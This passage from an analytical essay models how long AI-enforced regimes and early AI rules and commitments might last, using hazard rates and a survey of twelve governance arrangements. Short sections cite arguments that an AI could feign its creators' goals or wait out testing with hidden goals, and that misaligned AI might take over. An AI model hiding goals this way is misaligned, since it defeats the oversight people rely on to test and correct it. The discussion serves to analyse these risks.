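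The table uses the causes of instability that Finnveden and colleagues identify in past states. The annual risks are invented to show how the causes combine.

| Cause of reversal | Past example | What AI enforcement would do | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion or influence | Spain's conquest of the Aztecs | Leave it, unless one power dominates the world | 2% | 2% |
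| Leaders age and die | Soviet and Chinese successions | Remove it, if AI systems hold power | 1% | 0% |
| New technology favours other values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Leave it, until few discoveries remain | 1% | 1% |
| Supporters defect | Military coups | Remove it, if the AI systems stay loyal | 3% | 0% |
| Other people rebel | Revolutions | Reduce it | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 8% | 3.1% |

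Removing some causes of reversal extends an arrangement's life little while the others continue. In this example, AI enforcement raises the half-life only from about nine years to 22. If no foreign power could threaten the arrangement either, the half-life would be 63 years. If there were also no disruptive technologies left to invent, the half-life would be about 690 years.

It is unclear how much difference removing ageing would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

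Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A regime run entirely by loyal AI systems might not have this problem, but one that still relied on human officials would.

### Three ways to be durable

An AI-enforced arrangement could be durable in at least three ways. Its hazard might be low from the first day and stay constant. It might be fragile while its founders are still taking control and then become much safer once they finish. Or its hazard might keep falling, so that it is safer at age 200 than at age 100. The table gives an example of each.

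| | Low from the start | One drop, at age 20 | Halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at founding | 0.1% a year | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Hazard at age 30 | 0.1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Hazard at age 100 | 0.1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.005% a year |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 90% | 34% | 49% |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 0.005% | 0.002% | 49% |

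Finnveden and colleagues' argument mainly supports the first two patterns. Spare copies and loyal guards work as well on the first day as a thousand years later, so they lower the hazard without making it depend on age. Dominance explains the single drop, because rivals can stop the founders before they achieve it but not afterwards. As with Svolik's dictators, protecting an arrangement through its vulnerable years would have a lasting benefit only if its founders used the time to complete their control. After that, age would not make the arrangement any safer.

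Finnveden and colleagues suggest one way the hazard could keep falling. An institution could first invest enough in stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend its expected life to a few hundred years. This is hardening if the institution has to be in power to make the investments. But if the improvement comes from technology that anyone can buy, a newly founded institution would be just as safe, and the fall in hazard would be a period effect.

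They also argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 1% a year, the probability of this happening within 500 years is more than 99%. No arrangement would have to harden with age, because fragile arrangements would replace one another until a very stable one appeared.

An arrangement with a constant hazard can last on the scale they discuss only if that hazard is very low. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the hazard can't exceed about 0.00007% a year. Engineers would need more than four million years of operation without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the hazard was that low. They could instead run a million copies for a little over four years, but copies that shared a flaw would not provide independent evidence.

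### What it takes to last forever

An arrangement survives to age t with probability exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is its cumulative hazard, so it has some chance of never ending only if H(t) stays below a fixed limit at every age.

No constant hazard above zero meets this condition, and many falling hazards don't either. A hazard of c/t from age m onwards gives the Pareto curve, S(t) = (m/t)^c, which still goes to zero as t grows. So even an arrangement that follows the Lindy effect perfectly will eventually end.

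A 5% hazard that halves every ten years does meet the condition. Its total is

H(∞) = ∫₀^∞ 0.05 × 2^(−t/10) dt = 0.05 × 10/log(2) ≈ 0.72,

so the chance of never ending is exp(−0.72), or about 49%. Most of the danger comes early, and an arrangement that reaches the age of 50 has a 98% chance of lasting forever.

But even a tiny permanent risk would rule this out. If a flaw common to all the AI systems added a constant risk of 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would fall to 18%, and the chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about one in 45,000. An arrangement can last indefinitely only if every cause of reversal fades away quickly enough.

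### Lock-in escape velocity

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more direct case for a continually falling hazard in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely they will rule for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

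Whether the government could last forever depends on how likely it is to survive each stage. If the chance is always 90%, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which take about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, which take about ten million. Its hazard falls roughly as 0.15/t, too slowly to prevent it from ending eventually. If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later one, the government has an 81% chance of never ending. The leaders therefore have to make each stage safer than the shorter one before it, as well as plan for longer and longer stages.

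MacAskill argues in his essay that societies, which have always kept changing, could stop, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He is answering the objection that continued change will "wash out" the effects of our actions over long periods. People in the past lost control of the future because they died and could not choose their successors' values. Advanced AI might let leaders live indefinitely or design successors who agree with them.

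The roulette analogy shows that past change doesn't prove future change, but not that political change will stop. Friction slows a roulette ball on every spin, whereas the evidence from premodern states shows no similar force, since their hazard rate was either roughly constant or rose with age. MacAskill's case therefore depends on technologies that would make future institutions very different from past ones.

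But his conclusion doesn't require any particular government to last. Whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might affect the distant future even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically. An arrangement can end after thirty years and still have permanent effects, so we can't judge how much it mattered by how long it lasted.

In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill claimed that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity", which is closer to a claim about hardening. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a Crooked Timber blog post, calls this claim contentious. Sorting could explain some of the examples, because value systems that were easy to change would have disappeared before they had time to look rigid.

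### Learning, dependence and the loss of rivals

An AI-enforced arrangement could harden by learning from attempts to end it. Finnveden and colleagues write that a dominant institution could adapt each time it noticed a mistake. Suppose its opponents try to overthrow it once a decade, the first attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure halves the chance for the next. The institution would then have about a 51% chance of surviving every attempt, however many there were.

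The opponents might learn too. If they learned as fast as the institution, each attempt would still have a 30% chance of success, and the institution would have only a 3% chance of surviving ten of them. AI systems may have an advantage because copies can share what they learn, while failed rebels may be dead or in prison and unable to pass on what they learned. But an institution that deters every attempt has none to learn from, and some of its weaknesses may remain undiscovered.

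People may also come to depend on the AI systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once human institutions have lost enough of their abilities, rational institutions would not pay to restore them, because the money could go to highly effective AI systems instead. A tax office might reach this point if AI assessed every return for twenty years and nobody trained new inspectors.

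This would be hardening, because the inspectors' skills disappear only while the arrangement remains in force. The argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't measure how fast the skills disappear. Dependence on AI may also protect the use of AI better than it protects any particular rule. The tax office might be unable to work without its AI system but still easily give it a new tax code.

Third, the arrangement may lose its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that barriers to competition could make it practically impossible for later entrants to catch up with a leader. If a government has ten rivals that each add 0.5 percentage points to its annual hazard, and it absorbs them one by one, this part of its hazard falls from 5% to zero. That counts as hardening if the government has to survive to absorb them. If the rivals collapse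 for unrelated reasons, a newly founded government would benefit as much as an old one.

### New models and hidden goals

An institution that keeps its AI systems up to date may never complete this process. Each new model could have faults that its predecessor lacked, much as a major change seemed to return Finnish newspapers to the failure risk of young ones. Suppose a new model adds 5% a year to the institution's hazard when it is introduced, and this added risk halves every year as engineers find the faults.

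| How often the institution replaces its model | Average added hazard | Chance of surviving a century of this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3.6% a year | 3% |
| Every five years | 1.4% a year | 25% |
| Never | Falls towards zero | 93% |

If an institution regularly replaces its AI model, a hazard that would otherwise fall with age stays level on average. The institution could avoid this by keeping its first model, but a rival with a better one might then overtake it.

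Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could make each new model only slightly more capable than the last and have several older models check the new one's decisions. MacAskill suggests reloading the original AI to check that its successors still follow the constitution. These checks would fail if the old and new models made the same mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when AI systems with the same starting assumptions check each other, their blind spots spread and people become too confident in the results. It recommends tools that summarize an AI system's behaviour so that human experts can assess it.

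Other critics doubt that founders could give AI systems lasting goals at all. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI would pretend to have only the goals its creators gave it. On this view, AI agents would keep values they identified with, such as autonomy and creativity, but would not reliably keep goals imposed by others. According to Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other circumstances.

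Finnveden and colleagues would rely on testing and on interpretability tools, which reveal some of a system's internal reasoning. But they admit that a system might behave badly only in situations testers could not simulate. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to take over rather than ordinary politics to return. The original arrangement would end, but its replacement might be very hard to reverse.

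Hidden goals would also make a long record of good behaviour less reassuring. A faulty machine part may fail at any time, so fifty years without a failure is good evidence that the part is sound. An AI system that is waiting until it can achieve its hidden goals would also behave well for fifty years, and its hazard could then rise suddenly.

Testing each system separately might not be enough either. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies alignment in groups by simulating an economy in which AI agents grow hops and barley and have to trade to make beer. The agents start out alike but can drift, for instance towards selfishness. The paper suggests that agents might counteract this if their principles included restricting trade with selfish partners. An institution run by many AI systems might therefore need rules for how they treat each other as well as tests of each one's loyalty.

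### Calendar time and technological time

Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological progress and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power. If so, an arrangement could face far more challenges in a decade than it would now.

Suppose an arrangement faces a 1% risk of reversal for each year's worth of technological change at today's pace. Its half-life is about 69 years. If AI makes change ten times as fast, the risk becomes 10% per calendar year and the half-life shrinks to about seven years, but that half-life still spans the same amount of technological change.

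How faster change affects hardening depends on what causes the hardening. If an arrangement grows stronger by dealing with challenges, faster change speeds up both the danger and the learning. With change ten times as fast, a 5% annual hazard that halves every ten years becomes a 50% annual hazard that halves every year, and the chance of never ending is still 49%. But some kinds of hardening may need calendar time, such as the time for a generation to grow up under a rule. If challenges come ten times as fast but the hazard still takes ten years to halve, the chance of never ending falls to about 0.07%.

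Technological change may not continue forever. Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill both discuss technological maturity, the point at which people have made all the major discoveries. If 200 years' worth of change remains at today's pace, and each year's worth carries a 1% risk of ending an arrangement, the total hazard from new technology is 2. An arrangement founded now would then have a 14% chance of surviving all the remaining change, whether it took 200 years or 20. One founded when only 50 years' worth remained would have a 61% chance. Arrangements from the early AI era would face nearly all of the change.

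A commenter on MacAskill's short summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, similarly argues that technology, economic growth and population drive much of the change in values and institutions, so institutions should change more slowly once those three settle down. This would be a period effect, but it could allow an arrangement to last indefinitely without hardening, provided that every other risk also faded quickly enough.

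### Rival powers

If no single power dominates the world, an arrangement could fall to a foreign attack even if all its AI systems are loyal. MacAskill replies that technology might make defence much easier than attack, so several powers could each keep their territory indefinitely. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. For the advantage to last, defence would have to remain easier until technological maturity.

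Rival powers could also use AI to enforce treaties. Each country would have to verify that the other's military and law-enforcement systems would obey the agreement, and MacAskill expects this to require major advances in interpretability. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such an agreement could be designed to continue even if both sides came to regret it. In that case, it would survive only as long as the two governments could not regain control of the systems that enforced it.

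World government would remove foreign rivals but could increase the danger from cyberattacks. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a single attack might cause worldwide problems if power were centralized, but not if it were spread among many governments. Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty they mention when they discuss how much control a dominant institution would need.

They also note that an institution could use AI to prevent coups and still let people change it by voting. Its risk of reversal would then depend on the voters, however loyal its AI systems were.

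## How long have the first AI-era rules and commitments lasted?

Governments run by AI systems are still hypothetical, but governments and companies have been making rules about AI for several years. Some of the best-known rules ended or changed substantially within three years. There are enough cases to estimate the early hazard roughly, but not to show whether it falls with age.

### Twelve early arrangements

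The rule for including cases has to come first, because choosing them by how they turned out would bias the estimate. An arrangement qualifies if a government or a leading AI company publicly adopted it to control how companies develop or use AI, and if it was standing at some point between 1 January 2023 and 7 October 2026. Age runs from signing for American laws and from entry into force for the EU's AI Act. If only part of a document changed, the table lists that part and another that survived, because listing only the changed part would make the document look less stable than it is.

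| Arrangement | Start | What has happened since | Age at change (years) | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | March 2019 | Kept in a restructuring, October 2025 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | No withdrawal on record | – | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 19 September 2023 | Dropped, 24 February 2026 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's promise to have a Responsible Scaling Officer | 19 September 2023 | Still in its policy | – | 3.0 |
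| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked, 20 January 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed, with new priorities, June 2025 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed, with new priorities, February 2025 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | Delayed, August 2025; replaced, 14 May 2026 | 1.3 and 2.0 | 2.0 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 1 August 2024 | Postponed, 27 July 2026 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
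| EU bans on certain uses of AI | 1 August 2024 | In force, with more bans added | – | 2.2 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | In force | – | 1.0 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | In force | – | 8 days |

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was almost four years old when observation began, so only the years since January 2023 count.

### Repeal, weakening and delay

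Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The order's 15 months in force are weak evidence of its durability, because Biden was president throughout.

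Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The law would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on amendments. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. The state then agreed not to enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May, 47 days before the June start date, the governor signed a narrower replacement, which relies more on notifying people and starts in January 2027.

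Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI law could count as either abandonment or repair. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new bill "repeals and reenacts" the old provisions. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind the original law, also sponsored its replacement. He told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

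Anthropic's pledge is even harder to classify. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped this promise. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. The second version, for example, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it already had. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is not a commitment to pause.

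Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found capability thresholds hard to measure, that the political climate was against regulation, and that no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has kept its name through many revisions, reaching its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. The original lasted 13 months, while the four versions before 3.4 lasted between 27 and 43 days each. Counting every new version as a reversal would give eight reversals in under three years.

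The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the deadline for these systems to December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

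### Survival on paper

Several of the other arrangements still exist but have changed in ways that a record of endings would not show. The American and British institutes that test advanced AI models both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, as their governments gave more weight to national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute.

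OpenAI's nonprofit has come close to losing control of the company. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

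In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" after the restructuring of October 2025. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, slightly less than the $135 billion that Fortune (2025) reported for Microsoft's. Because the nonprofit doesn't own most of the shares, its control depends on its power to appoint the company's directors. The same people can sit on both boards, but the Delaware Department of Justice's conditions require the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

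The White House commitments of 2023 show that a promise can remain in place without evidence that it is being kept. Sixteen companies eventually signed them, agreeing among other things to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence, but the government created no way to check.

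These commitments could also end because they succeeded. According to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. A new law could therefore end the commitments but make their content more secure.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single way of testing models. Executives of six companies signed it, and all of those companies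 except xAI had already signed the 2023 commitments.

When these rules and commitments change seems to depend more on upcoming deadlines and elections than on their age. The EU and Colorado acted shortly before their rules would have begun imposing costs, and Anthropic rewrote its policy before its models reached the levels with the strictest requirements. An AI rule that has lasted two years without imposing much cost has therefore barely been tested.

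### Estimating the hazard from a few reversals

As with the listed companies, the estimated hazard is the number of endings divided by the total years observed, which is 26.9 for the twelve arrangements. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a reversal.

| What counts as a reversal | Cases | Arrangement-years | Estimated hazard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal without a replacement | 1: the executive order | 28.0 | 4% a year | 0.1% to 20% |
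| Any repeal, replacement or abandonment | 3: adds Colorado's law and Anthropic's pledge | 26.9 | 11% a year | 2% to 33% |
| Postponement as well | 4: adds the EU duties | 26.0 | 15% a year | 4% to 39% |
| A new name and new priorities as well | 6: adds both institutes | 23.0 | 26% a year | 10% to 57% |

The number of arrangement-years changes with the definition of reversal because each arrangement is observed only until its first reversal. Under the narrowest definition, Colorado's law and Anthropic's pledge count as still running in a weaker form.

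Three reversals in 26.9 arrangement-years are too few to estimate the hazard precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 33% a year, so the half-life could be anywhere from two to 30 years. If the true hazard were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more reversals, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer.

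The reversal rate also depends on when age starts. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties never applied to anyone, so both drop out if age runs only from the day a rule starts to apply. That leaves two reversals in 22 arrangement-years, or 9% a year.

The intervals are also valid only if reversals happen independently, and these three probably did not. The Trump administration revoked the executive order and joined the lawsuit against Colorado, and Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons for rewriting its policy. The three reversals may reflect a single period effect. If so, the uncertainty is wider than the table shows, and the hazard could be very different under another administration.

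The estimates are probably also too high because reversals prompt news reports and legal briefings, while few people write about a policy because it still applies. The twelve arrangements are prominent examples, and many others would meet the same inclusion rule. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. If those frameworks have lasted two years on average and none has been reversed, including them would lower the main estimate from 11% to about 6%. But companies may have quietly stopped keeping some promises, and the estimates would miss those reversals too.

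Even an estimate of 6% is high compared with the roughly 1% of young American federal programmes that ended each year. But companies can change their own policies, and presidents can revoke executive orders, without a legislative vote, so a sample that includes both should have a higher hazard than one made up of laws.

### The rule of three

If no arrangement has ended, it is more useful to estimate how high the hazard could be without making the lack of reversals surprising. Dividing reversals by years would give a hazard of zero, which would mean that the arrangements last forever.

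With a constant hazard h, the chance of seeing no reversals in T arrangement-years is exp(−hT). This chance falls to 5% when hT equals −log(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. If we see no reversals, we can therefore be 95% confident that the hazard is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The White House commitments have lasted 3.2 years. Counted as one arrangement, they give an upper limit on the hazard rate of 3/3.2, or 94% a year, which rules out almost nothing. If we count each company's promise separately and assume that none has withdrawn, the sixteen promises total about 49 years and the limit drops to 6%. But a single new law could end all sixteen at once, so the 6% limit is too low.

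Showing that the hazard is below 1% a year would take 300 arrangement-years without a reversal, such as a hundred independent rules that each last three years.

### Why the shape is still unknown

We can also group the observed years by age to see whether the arrangements became more durable with age. We observed ten of the arrangements through their whole first year, and none ended during it. Two ended in their second year, over 8.2 observed arrangement-years, and one in its third, over 4.7. The estimated hazard is therefore zero in the first year, 24% in the second and 22% in the third.

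The absence of endings in the first year looks like the honeymoon of newly registered firms, but chance could easily explain it. If each arrangement had a constant 11% chance of ending each year, all ten would survive their first year about one time in three. The data on later years are even less informative, because only OpenAI's nonprofit control has been observed past age four.

Studying more AI rules of the same age would not show whether the hazard falls in later years. If governments and companies had adopted a thousand AI rules in 2023, researchers could now measure the hazard over the first three years precisely, but they would still have no data for year ten or year thirty.

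### Three forecasts for a three-year-old rule

Long forecasts therefore depend on assumptions about hazards at ages that no AI rule has reached. The table applies three such assumptions to a rule that is now three years old. The first is a constant hazard of 10% a year, close to the main estimate. The second is the median version of the Lindy effect, under which the rule has an even chance of lasting another three years. The third is a split-population model in which a tenth of new rules can never be reversed and the rest have a constant hazard of 10% a year.

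| Chance of lasting | Constant hazard | Median Lindy rule | A tenth immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another year | 90% | 75% | 92% |
| Another 10 years | 37% | 23% | 45% |
| Another 30 years | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| Another 300 years | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1% | 13% |

The 13% comes from sorting. Out of 1,000 new rules, 100 would be immune, and about 667 of the other 900 would survive three years. The immune rules would then make up 100 of the 767 left, and only they would have a realistic chance of lasting another three centuries.

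A constant hazard and a partly immune group would be very hard to tell apart for years. Of 100 three-year-old rules, we would expect 90 to survive the next year under a constant hazard and 92 if part of the group were immune. After ten years, the expected numbers would be 37 and 45, a gap that chance could still hide. After 30 years they would be 5 and 17, a much clearer difference, but someone deciding in 2026 whether to support a rule can't wait that long.

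The 300-year forecast also depends almost entirely on the share of rules assumed to be immune. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of lasting another 300 years would be 1.3%, and if it were 50%, the chance would be 57%. Nine of the twelve arrangements are still standing under the main definition, so the data do not rule out any of these shares. Waiting would reveal only slowly whether a particular rule is immune. If 10% of rules were immune at the start, three more years without a reversal would raise the chance that a particular rule is immune from 13% to 17%.
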